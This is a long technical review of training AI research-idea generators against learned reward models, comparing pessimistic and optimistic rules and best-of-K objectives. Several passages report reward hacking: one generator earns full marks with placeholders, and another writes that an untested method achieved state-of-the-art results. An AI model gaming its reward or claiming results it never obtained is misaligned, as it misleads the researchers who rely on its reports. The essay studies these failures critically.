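However, much of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. The larger generator still beat its untrained version in 73.0% of pairs when Tong's team trained it against a judge that had learned nothing from citations. That is about three quarters of the gain, measured from the 50% expected of equally good generators. Training against almost any competent language model may produce ideas that other language models favor. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it isn't known whether the remaining quarter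 reflects better research.

Kale and colleagues criticize this approach because the paired papers usually have different research goals, so the judge might just learn which topics are popular. Their reward model instead scores an idea together with its goal. They sorted papers into five levels by citations per year, from "very low" (at most about 0.3) to "very high" (40 or more), and had a language model extract the goal and the idea from each paper, leaving out the findings. They then trained the reward model to predict the level. It predicted the exact level for 48.0% of the test papers, compared with about 20% for guessing, and was within one level for 90.6%.

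The reward model produces a probability for each of the five levels, but the reward uses only the predicted level. The levels earn 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 points. Consider three ideas with different predictions:

| Prediction | Reward used | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly medium | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 55% medium, 45% very high | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| 55% medium, 45% very low | 2.50 | 1.38 |

All three earn the same reward because "medium" is the most likely level for each. A designer could instead have used the distribution's average, or a low or high point, as the reward without training anything else. The average would have been a proper plain estimate, but a low or high point would have been a poor substitute for pessimism or optimism because this distribution mixes model uncertainty with outcome risk.

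For each goal, the generator wrote four ideas, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. If all four received the same level, training could not favor any of them, which would happen less often with average rewards. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was supposed to limit drift. Kale's team measured each idea's lead over its group in standard deviations. Under the earlier formula, a lead of one standard deviation would multiply an idea's relative probability by e^100 in the best solution. A penalty that weak limits drift very little, so the length of training probably determined how far the generator drifted.

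Three GPT models then judged whether each new idea was impactful relative to the published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, the share of impactful ideas rose from 30.66% for the starting model to 51.66% after reinforcement learning. Training the generator to imitate the published ideas, without a reward, had lowered the share to 26.61%. All three judges ranked the reward-trained generator first, but GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of its ideas impactful, while GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% impactful.

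Some of the gain may come from how the ideas are written. In an example about detecting faked faces, the trained generator wrote that its proposed method had achieved state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody had run the method. The published discussion praises the idea as concrete. A reward model trained to recognize highly cited papers could easily give high scores to text that only reads like one.

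Gu and colleagues built their system, TIGER, with this problem in mind. They trained a separate reward model on the ratings from each of their two doctoral students and three language models, then froze all five. During training, the generator writes eight ideas per request. Another language model rewrites each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scores it, so that promotional language doesn't raise the score. TIGER then subtracts the five quality penalties from the score. The unfaithfulness penalty applies to ideas that present hoped-for outcomes as findings.

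The evaluation compared ideas from the trained generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The three language models whose ratings had trained the reward models each judged 76 pairs and chose TIGER's idea in 56.6% to 68.4% of them. Of the two doctoral students, one chose TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. The students' results are encouraging but weak, since choosing at random would favor TIGER in at least 19 of 30 pairs about 10% of the time and in at least 17 about 29% of the time.

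The experiments that removed parts of the system are more informative. With the same language model judging, the full system beat a version without quality penalties in 69 of 76 pairs, and beat a version that kept the penalties but dropped the learned preferences in 51 of 76. Checking for known faults therefore mattered more than the learned preferences. Gu's team used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, so nothing in the reward kept the generator near the kinds of ideas that the researchers had rated.

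Whether TIGER could be online depends on the goal. If the goal is to please one researcher, fresh ratings are true results and take minutes to collect. The doctoral students' 60 comparisons could have started a second round, but Gu's team used them only for evaluation. If the goal is research that works, someone has to carry out the studies, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

None of the three systems returned a measurement of true value to its reward model, so all three are offline, with no rounds remaining, and a bonus for uncertainty would not help any of them. They also make no deduction for uncertainty, so they are closest to the plain-estimate rule. The Bayesian argument supports that rule for a final choice only if the scores have been shrunk. Nobody has outcomes for the generated ideas, so none of the three systems uses them to shrink its scores.

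### Repairing the judge between training runs

An outer loop can also return feedback that is weaker than a result. Salimi and colleagues' generator had learned to earn full marks with placeholders, so they read its outputs during training and changed the judge in response. They tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge and compared them on 177 generated ideas from several training runs. Seven experts had labeled whether each idea really matched the method of the published paper.

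The original judge was a single call to a language model, and 85% of the ideas it accepted were real matches. The final version is a debate among three agents that all run on the same language model. Two "analysts" compare the idea with the paper and can revise their assessments in later rounds after reading each other's arguments. An "evaluator" reads the discussion and decides whether to accept the idea. Every idea this version accepted was a real match, but it accepted only 30% of the real matches.

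This strictness is a simple form of pessimism, because doubt counts against the idea. Salimi's team accepted the missed matches because a generator learns to exploit false rewards. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, the trained model scored higher than its starting version for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model had an advantage, because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel.

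The generator may still be able to exploit the judge, despite the judge's perfect record on the 177 ideas. If the judge found 30% of the real matches, it accepted at most 53 ideas, and 53 correct acceptances in a row are still consistent with an error rate of about 5%. The 177 ideas also came from generators trained against earlier judges. Training a generator against the new judge will push it toward whatever errors are left, and the 177 ideas may not include examples of them.

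The experts' labels corrected mistakes about whether an idea matched a paper. They couldn't correct mistakes about an idea's value, because the reward is defined by the published method, and a better idea that differs from it still gets no reward. Reading outputs and repairing the judge is worthwhile under any of the three rules, but it doesn't provide the information that would justify an optimistic bonus.

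### How well language models judge research

All of these systems rely on language models to judge ideas, either as the reward model or as the final evaluator. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers rated them individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

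Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, the estimate was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, all with ratings that differ by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with its labels 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing, although the uncertainty for each was about ten percentage points in either direction.

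The model did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers 69% of the time. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to measure this precisely, but the possible weakness matters because all three idea generators learn from comparisons between ideas written for the same request. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that one cause is that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question.

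A language model can predict citations for more than 80% of Tong's pairs yet do little better than chance here because the tasks differ. Tong's pairs are finished papers with clearly different citation counts, and their abstracts usually report findings, which a proposal doesn't have yet. Some models may also have seen discussions of the older papers during their original training. A reward model's accuracy on published papers therefore probably overestimates its accuracy on new ideas.

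*TASTE* is a limited measure of true value because it compares models with researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that could search the literature or run a small experiment might do better. Even so, someone who uses a language model to score research proposals should assume wide margins of error until there is better evidence. A second language model's approval of the winning ideas doesn't count as a result coming back, because the two models may share the same mistakes.

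### Pessimistic training and optimistic testing

A developer who can run some experiments can combine pessimism and optimism in a staged design. The inner loop gets no results while it runs, so the argument for pessimism applies there. The argument for optimism applies to choosing which ideas to test, because those tests produce results.

1. Fit the reward model to all the results so far, including the failures.
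2. Train the generator against a lower bound on the score, then sample a pool of ideas from it.
3. Remove broken ideas and test those with the highest upper bounds.
4. Add the results to the data and start again, reducing the bonus as the last round approaches.

These steps can work against each other, because an optimistic choice can't pick uncertain ideas that pessimistic training has already removed from the pool. Suppose the generator initially writes only conventional ideas like A and unconventional ones like C, with ten like A for every one like C. A pool of 100 ideas then contains about nine like C. After training on the lower bounds, which were 0.57 for A and 0.30 for C, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the generator writes ideas like A about 149 times as often as ideas like C. The expected number like C drops to 0.7 per 100, and there is about an even chance that the pool contains none.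 Training instead on the plain estimates, 0.62 for A and 0.55 for C, would leave nearly five.

One remedy is to take some of the pool from the generator as it was before training. If 20 of the 100 ideas come from there, about two will be like C. Another remedy is to use pessimism in the inner loop only to prevent exploitation, for instance by penalizing known faults and removing extreme outputs, and to deal with ordinary uncertainty when choosing which ideas to test.

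Most of the evidence on staged training comes from simulated robots. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied policies that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue learning from real rewards in the simulator. They concluded that which methods work well on a task depends on whether the policy after offline training performs better or worse than the behavior recorded in the dataset. The second stage should stay close to the policy if it performs better, and keep using the old data if it performs worse, for example by drawing half of each training batch from the dataset.

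They tested this in 63 settings, combining 21 tasks and datasets with three offline training methods. The results matched the prediction in 45 settings and were the opposite in 3. For research ideas, the equivalent would be to compare the results of the generator's first tested ideas with those of similar past projects. If the generator's ideas did worse, the developers should go back to the original data and starting model instead of building on the trained one.

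That comparison needs more results than many laboratories have. With ten results scored between 0 and 1, the standard error of their average can be as large as 0.16, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. Mistakes also cost more. Li and colleagues split the best performance reached in the second stage into three parts:

best performance = performance before the stage + worst drop during it + recovery from the lowest point

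If a policy starts at 0.60, falls to 0.45 and then climbs to 0.70, the drop is 0.15 and the recovery is 0.25. In a simulator, the drop wastes only computing time. In a research program, the laboratory carries out a series of real projects that do worse than the ones it would have chosen before the drop.

### Does conservative training make later exploitation worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that pessimism in the first stage is harmful later, contrary to what a staged design assumes. They first used direct preference optimization to train three versions of a language model on recorded preferences between chat responses, with the coefficient β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. This coefficient works like the weight on a KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

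In the second stage, each version answered the grade-school problems in GSM8K and trained on the average score from three small reward models. The researchers also tracked whether the answers were correct but didn't use this in training. They measured damage by how far the reward models' average score rose above accuracy, each relative to its starting value, added up over the run. The damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

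Sahoo's team argue that conservative training narrows the range of responses, which leaves the second stage fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models' errors. Their data give this explanation little support, because entropy, which measures how varied the word choices are, was almost identical across the three versions (0.81 to 0.82). The proof in the appendix implies that entropy should rise with β, although the paper presents it as showing that entropy falls.

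The measure of damage is also fragile because it divides by starting values. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula would give this value if accuracy had started at zero and later reached 36%, because it would then divide by a tiny constant meant only to prevent division by zero. The measure counts negative gaps as no damage, so if this is what happened, the least conservative version may look safe partly because it got every answer wrong in its first test.

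The experiment's conclusion is uncertain for two other reasons. It compared only three versions, and three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Versions with a larger β also had a stronger penalty for drift in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that penalty from the effect of conservative training in the first stage.

Most importantly, the three reward models stayed fixed during the second stage and received no correct answers, so the stage isn't online in the sense that matters for optimism. The experiment therefore tests a series of inner loops and provides little evidence about a design in which real results correct the scores between rounds.

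It does give a reason to distrust simple estimates of uncertainty. Responses from the most conservative version were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those from the least conservative version, but the reward models disagreed about them more. A pessimistic rule based on distance would have penalized the conservative version's responses less, while one based on disagreement would have penalized them more. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which estimate is right. People could carry out a few randomly chosen ideas from each version, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on either estimate.

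## Whether the average idea or the best idea counts

Pessimism's guarantee and the Bayesian argument for using the plain estimate both concern the value of a single choice. A research program can often try several ideas and keep the best result, in which case choosing the ideas with the highest individual averages can be a mistake.

Suppose idea A is certain to be worth 0.62 and idea B 0.65, while idea C is equally likely to be worth 0.80 or 0.30. A laboratory can carry out two of the three and will use whichever turns out better.

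| Ideas carried out | Average value of the two | Expected value of the better one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.635 | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.585 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.725 |

The pair A and B has the highest average but the lowest expected best. Carrying out A as well as B adds nothing, because B always turns out better. Adding C to B instead raises the expected best by 0.075, because C beats B by 0.15 half the time and the laboratory can use B otherwise. If C's bad outcome were 0 instead of 0.30, C's average would drop to 0.40, but B and C together would still have an expected best of 0.725.

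Ranking by averages or by the lower bounds in the earlier table picks A and B. Ranking by upper bounds picks C and B, which is the right pair. The usual reason for optimism doesn't apply here, because there are no later choices that a result on C could improve. The laboratory needs only several attempts and a trustworthy test at the end, and doesn't have to update the reward model. A developer with a fixed reward model, who has no use for an exploration bonus, may therefore still have a reason to favor spread.

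It also doesn't matter whether the spread comes from model uncertainty or outcome risk, so the probabilities from Kale's reward model, which mix the two, would be usable here. Suppose a laboratory has an idea certain to be "medium" on that model's citation scale, worth 2.50 points. Adding an idea with a 55% chance of "medium" and a 45% chance of "very high" raises the expected score of the best idea to 3.63. If the 45% chance is of "very low" instead, the expected score of the best idea stays at 2.50, and the laboratory loses only the cost of the trial.

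Spread matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose two generators produce ideas whose true values are normally distributed, the first with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the second with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With one attempt, the first generator is better by 0.10 on average. With four attempts, the expected values of their best ideas are about equal, and with ten, they are 0.68 for the first and 0.73 for the second. The same arithmetic produces the optimizer's curse when the spread is in the estimates, but here the spread is in the true values, so the gain is real.

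### Weitzman's rule for costly trials

Trials cost money, and a laboratory that runs them one at a time can stop when it has a good enough result. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best plan for this situation. In its model, each project is a closed box with a fee for opening it and a known probability distribution for the reward inside. The rewards are independent, and the searcher keeps only the best one found.

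The solution gives each box a reservation value z. Leaving out the discount for delay, z is the number that satisfies

cost of opening = average of max(0, reward − z)

Each box has a value z, defined so that a searcher who already had a result worth z would be indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. The rule is to open the closed box with the highest z, and to stop once the best result so far exceeds the z of every box still closed. Each z depends only on its own box, so the searcher can score each project separately, however long the list is.

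If each trial costs 0.02, the reservation values are 0.60 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.76 for C. The searcher therefore tries C first, stops if it is worth 0.80, and otherwise tries B. This earns 0.695 on average after trial costs. Trying B first earns 0.685, because B's value of 0.65 is below C's reservation value, so the searcher always tries C too. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar example the same way. C remains the best first choice as long as a trial costs less than 0.15.

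The reservation value rises with outcome risk because the formula ignores how far a reward falls below z. Suppose C's average stays at 0.55 while its two outcomes move apart:

| C's possible values | Reservation value |
|---|---|
| 0.70 or 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 or 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 or 0.15 | 0.91 |

UCB, by contrast, would give almost no bonus to a long shot with well-known odds, such as the antibiotic screen from the first section. At a cost of 0.02, Weitzman's rule gives a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 1 a reservation value of 0.80. A one-in-two chance of a reward of 0.2 has the same average but a reservation value of only 0.16.

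Weitzman illustrates the rule with two ways to make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal odds. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, faster, less variable and better on average, yet the best plan starts with omega. The gain is tiny, though. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the expected net present value is 56.3 when starting with omega and 55.9 when starting with alpha.

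The preference for long shots also depends on some successes being worth more than others. If every success has the same value, a project's reservation value is that value minus the ratio of the project's cost to its chance of success, so the searcher should start with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A funder who only wants someone to solve a particular problem has no reason to prefer an unlikely method, unless it is cheaper.

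The best order changes if attempts are free but limited in number. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies the expected best result of K attempts. In a version of its example, a safe option returns 0.5 with 90% probability, a risky one returns 1 with 25% probability, and both otherwise return nothing. With two attempts, the best plan fixed in advance uses each option once and earns 0.5875 on average. A plan that starts with the safe option earns 0.6075 if it then switches to the risky one after a success and repeats the safe one after a failure. Under Weitzman's rule, the searcher tried C first because an early success saves a fee. Here the safe option goes first because its result determines whether the searcher already has 0.5 if the second attempt fails. The plan depends on earlier results only through the best one so far,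 so it still needs no update to the reward model.

### When spread doesn't help

If the laboratory can carry out only one idea, B is the better choice, because its average is 0.65 and C's is 0.55. In Weitzman's example, a firm that can develop only one technology expects 55.5 from alpha and 19.7 from omega. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover cases where the searcher can open only one box, or several but not all.

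A failed idea can also do harm beyond the wasted trial. Choosing B and C instead of A and B gains 0.075 on average, but C fails half the time. If each failure does harm worth more than 0.15, for example by injuring a patient in a clinical trial, that harm outweighs the gain on average.

A third problem is that ideas may fail together. Suppose the laboratory carries out two ideas like C. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one is worth 0.80, and the expected best is 0.675. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the expected best is only 0.55. It would still be 0.55 with ten ideas that shared the assumption, though ten independent ideas would almost certainly include a success. The problem is serious under model uncertainty because a reward model that is wrong about one idea in an unfamiliar field will probably be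 wrong in the same direction about similar ideas. A generator that writes fifty variations on one theme may therefore give the laboratory little more than one attempt.

Finally, someone has to recognize the best idea. Suppose the final test reports whether C turned out well or badly and is right with probability q, and the laboratory uses C if the report is good and B otherwise. The expected value is

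0.475 + 0.25 × q

With a perfect test the laboratory gets 0.725, but at q = 0.7 it does no better than if it used B without trying C. At q = 0.6, the rate at which the best language model in *TASTE* agreed with researchers, it gets 0.625. *TASTE* measured agreement on a different task, but a language model's opinion is probably too weak to be the final test here.

If the same reward model scores the ideas and picks the final one, as in best-of-N sampling, the final choice uses no new information, and more spread in the scores only means more overrated ideas to choose from.

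### An experiment that ran the ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, avoided this problem by carrying out the generated ideas. They built an automated executor, in which a language model turns each idea into changes to an existing program. The model samples ten versions in parallel and can revise those that don't fit the program. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and the system runs the experiment and returns the score.

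The researchers used two tasks. In the first, the idea has to improve the method for training a small language model to solve math problems, and the score is the model's accuracy after a fixed amount of time. The second is to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible. To keep every run the same length during the search, the researchers trained for 25 minutes and scored each run as 1 divided by the final error. They also locked the evaluation code, because some ideas in early development had let the model see the words it was supposed to predict.

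In evolutionary search, the language model that writes the ideas doesn't change, but its prompt includes earlier ideas and their results. After the first round, half of the new ideas combined ideas that had beaten the baseline, and this share grew over the remaining rounds. The rest had to be different from earlier ideas. Each round had 50 ideas on the first task and 80 on the second.

| | Baseline | Best idea from search | Best human result |
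|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy comes from a Stanford class that had the same task as an assignment, and the human training time comes from a public competition. The search result is the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation problems, so its 0.6-point lead over the best student could be luck. The 21-point gain over the baseline is much too large for that. Si and colleagues also compared 240 ideas from search with 240 drawn independently, and search did clearly better. But only one of the three language models they tried kept improving as the search continued. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that the search found better settings and algorithmic improvements but no fundamentally new methods.

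### Why reinforcement learning raised only the average

The same researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a generator on the measured results, with the common method that favors ideas that score above their group's average. On the second task, they ran 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs at each training step. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero.

The average score rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 on the first and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the second. The best score in each batch fluctuated without improving. On the second task, the generator converged on two simple ideas. One replaced a standard network component with a similar one, and the other averaged the model's weights over training. These two made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. The generator's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning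 more often failed to run.

The scoring explains much of this. On the second task, an idea that matches the baseline scores about 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search scored about 0.318. That best idea therefore scores only 0.011 more than one that matches the baseline, while an idea whose code crashes scores 0.307 less. An idea as good as the search's best would have a lower average score than one that matches the baseline unless its code ran at least 96% as often. The share of working programs rose from 63% to 80%, which could account for the whole rise in the average even if no idea beat the baseline.

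Si's team tried three remedies: putting earlier results into the prompt, rewarding longer outputs, and penalizing ideas that resembled those of the previous step. The length reward stopped the reasoning from shrinking, and the similarity penalty kept the ideas varied, but neither clearly improved scores. The team stopped all three runs early, so these negative results are weak evidence.

The rewards in this experiment were real measurements, with no margin subtracted for uncertainty. The generator still narrowed to safe ideas, because reliable small successes have a higher average reward than ambitious ideas that often crash. A designer who sees this narrowing therefore can't conclude that pessimism caused it, and removing a pessimistic penalty may not fix it. Some crashes reflected the executor's limits rather than the idea's quality, so a better executor would reduce the problem.

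A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily help either. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained generators to propose software improvements, using three reward models that had learned from past code changes. The reward models ranked pairs of changes correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. As accuracy rose, the share of generated ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5%. The wording stayed almost as varied, so a developer who checked only the wording would have missed the change.

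Zou and colleagues' remedy lowers the rewards of ideas from method families that usually score well, but the best idea from each family in a batch keeps its full reward. On a public benchmark, they checked whether at least one of eight generated ideas belonged to the right family of methods. This happened in 78.3% of cases before reinforcement learning, 69.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 91.3% after the corrected version.

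They also implemented ideas in a working recommendation system. The top-ranked idea improved the system 69% of the time with the correction and 68% without it. The chance that at least one of the top three ideas improved it rose from 79% to 83% with the correction. The gain was larger for three attempts than for one, as we would expect from more varied ideas, though the difference is small.

### Training for the best of a batch

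Developers can also change what the training maximizes. According to *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective* (2026), reinforcement learning increasingly optimizes the best of K samples instead of the mean. A simple version credits each idea with how much it raises the best score in its batch. If three ideas score 0.62, 0.65 and 0.80, the third gets 0.15 and the others get nothing.

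Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a smoother version. They train a language model on a single problem, with the aim of finding one excellent solution, and maximize

log( average of e^(β × reward) )

When β is close to zero, this ranks options by their average reward, and as β grows the ranking depends increasingly on the best outcomes. B ranks above C until β reaches about 3.6, after which C ranks higher. No single β worked well across tasks, so the method adjusts β during training to limit how far the model moves.

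One problem was to write a fast GPU program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The method generated 25,600 programs over 50 training steps and timed them. It could also start new attempts from earlier solutions, favoring those that had led to the best single result. The table shows the running time of the fastest program from each version, in microseconds. The fastest human-written program took 1,371 microseconds.

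| Training | Building on earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the best outcomes | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Maximizes the average | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

In the versions that built on earlier solutions, training for the average was barely better than no training, while training for the best outcomes beat the human record. When every attempt started from scratch, the objective made almost no difference. The comparison covers one problem and reports one program per version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the alternatives.

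The method needs rewards that a program can measure on a continuous scale, which most research ideas don't have. Using a learned reward model instead would be risky, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, where overestimates are most common. At β = 10, overrating an idea by 0.15 multiplies its weight by about 4.5.

Even with accurate rewards, this kind of objective needs more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that learning a nearly optimal policy for the best of K attempts can take about K times as many samples as learning one for the average. With many attempts, a small error in the estimated chance of a rare success greatly changes the expected best result. A laboratory that plans to carry out ten ideas may therefore need about ten times as much data to learn which kinds of idea to include, and the expected best result depends mostly on rare successes, of which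 the laboratory has the fewest examples.

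## What each rule does to unconventional directions

Whether pessimism shuts out unconventional ideas, as critics often complain, and whether optimism would help, depends on what is wrong with the score. The reward model may have very little data on the idea. It may have plenty of data but biased labels, because the field has often seen and dismissed such ideas. Or the idea may be nonsense that looks original enough to earn a high score. The rules treat these three cases differently, although people call all of them "unconventional".

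This example compares the conventional idea A from the earlier table with three invented alternatives. The first is to bury microphones in farmland and estimate the number of earthworms from the sounds. The training data contain only four similar ideas. The second is to treat chronic infections with viruses that kill bacteria. Suppose the training data contain 625 such proposals, nearly all with low ratings because reviewers have marked them down as old-fashioned for decades. The third is to predict earthquakes by applying quantum error correction to seismograph records. It reads like a highly cited paper, but it can't work because quantum error correction repairs information stored in quantum states, and seismograph records contain no such information.

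The margins below are again 0.5/√n, and the true values are part of the example.

| Idea | True value | Score | n | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (conventional) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Microphones | 0.80 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Viruses | 0.75 | 0.30 | 625 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Earthquakes | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Pessimism picks A, while optimism and the plain estimate both pick the earthquake idea. None of the rules picks either of the good unconventional ideas. Optimism would pick the microphone idea only if someone removed the nonsense first.

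### Too little data

Pessimism ranks the microphone idea low only because the data are thin, a drawback that the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. Optimism gives the idea a chance of being tried.

If every idea is unfamiliar, the strictest form of pessimism can't rank them. It gives each idea the lowest value that any reward function consistent with the data would assign. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example with two candidate responses to a prompt that is missing from the training data. Only the first response is good under some reward functions that fit the data, and only the second is good under others, so both get zero.

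Taking the minimum can throw away useful information. If three reward functions fit equally well and two of them favor the first response, the first response averages 0.67 and the second averages 0.33, but the minimum is zero for both. Subtracting the same margin from both averages would keep the ranking.

### Biased labels

The virus idea has a different problem, which a simple equation shows:

score = true value + bias in the labels + luck

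More labels reduce the random error, which is the only part the margin a/√n covers. The bias, −0.45 here, stays the same however many labels the same reviewers add. The optimistic bonus for the idea is only 0.02, and raising a doesn't help because the bonus for A is always 2.5 times as large.

The idea therefore goes untested under all three rules. Training several reward models wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would all learn from the same reviewers. In the hiring study, the bonus favored applicants with uncommon characteristics, so it would have done almost nothing for a group that recruiters had interviewed often and judged unfairly.

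### Nonsense with a high score

Pessimism keeps the earthquake idea below A, but only because the reward model was trained on few texts like it. If the proposal used the standard language of seismology and the uncertainty estimate counted 100 similar texts, the idea's lower bound would be 0.70 and pessimism would pick it too. Optimism makes the problem worse, since it adds the largest bonus to the idea that already has the highest score.

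Complete nonsense is an extreme case, but attractive ideas that disappoint may be common. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas about language processing, 24 from a language model and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, with the ratings reviewers gave the same ideas before they were carried out.

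| Rating | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. A reward model trained on the first ratings would have learned to score the AI ideas 0.8 points higher overall, but they scored 0.6 points lower in the later ratings. That final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. The generator was also built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the drop may be smaller for current models. But even within each group, the first ratings mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was negative.

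### Evidence that could separate the cases

The margin can't separate the microphones from the earthquake idea, because the reward model has equally little data on both. Other evidence can.

| Evidence | Microphones | Viruses | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the score | High | Low | High |
| Expert check of the reasoning | Sound | Sound | Unsound |
| Results compared with the score | Better | Better | Worse |

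A seismologist could reject the earthquake idea in minutes. The microphone idea needs a small field trial, because experts can confirm that the reasoning is sound but not that earthworms are loud enough.

The virus idea is the hardest to find, because developers have little reason to question a score with so much data behind it. They could check whether similar projects that went ahead despite low ratings did better than other projects with the same ratings. However, those projects may have been the best of their kind. Carrying out a few randomly chosen low-rated ideas would give fairer evidence.

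### When pessimism copies the record

With enough pessimism, the rewards may hardly matter. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on recorded behavior after replacing the true rewards with wrong ones. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. They set every reward to zero, drew the rewards at random, or reversed their sign so that hopping forward counted as bad. The resulting policies often did much better than the recorded behavior, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

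This happened because of how pessimism interacted with the data. A pessimistic method gives low values to actions that lead to situations missing from the record. The recordings stopped whenever the robot fell, so the only way to stay within the record for long was to keep hopping. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves this problem:

maximize the given reward, subject to staying within the recorded situations

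If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, a wrong reward does little harm. In a small grid world, Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method learned the same successful policy from each of three wrong rewards, while plain imitation of the data failed.

Li's team found limits to this effect when they trained about 16,000 policies with five methods. When the recordings contained varied behavior, a policy could stay within the record in many ways, and policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on true ones. On a running task where every recording had the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards in most cases did at best about as well as the recorded behavior. On a walking task, conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards. The effect therefore requires both enough pessimism and data that happen to favor good behavior.

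A research idea is a single choice, so it has no equivalent of a recording's length, but pessimism still favors what the data already covers. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0 to an idea on a topic with 2,500 labeled papers and a perfect score of 1 to an idea on a topic with just one. At the 95% margin, with a = 1.36, their lower bounds are −0.03 and −0.36, so the idea that scored 0 wins. With the wider margin for a thousand ideas, a = 2.30, it also beats a perfect score on any topic with up to four papers. If a designer raises a to 6, it beats a perfect score on a topic with 25 papers. In each of these comparisons, the idea on the topic with 2,500 papers would also win if the scores were reversed.

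A very pessimistic generator will write about the topics most common in the record, so the taste model will choose only among well-covered topics. Tong et al. and Kale et al. both trained their reward models on published papers, which leave out ideas that nobody funded or managed to publish.

That gap is partly useful. The literature leaves out many projects that collapsed, just as the recordings stopped when the robot fell, so a generator that stays close to published work should avoid some unworkable proposals even if its reward model is useless. But Li and colleagues warn that the data can also be biased against what the user wants, in which case even correct rewards won't produce the right behavior. If funders have turned away risky projects for decades, a very pessimistic generator will avoid them too, even if its reward model would score them correctly.

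Developers can test how much of a generator's quality comes from staying near the record by training a second generator with the same penalty on shuffled scores. If experts find its ideas about as good as the original's, most of the quality comes from that closeness. In a related test by Tong's team, a judge that had learned nothing from citations still produced about three quarters of the gain.

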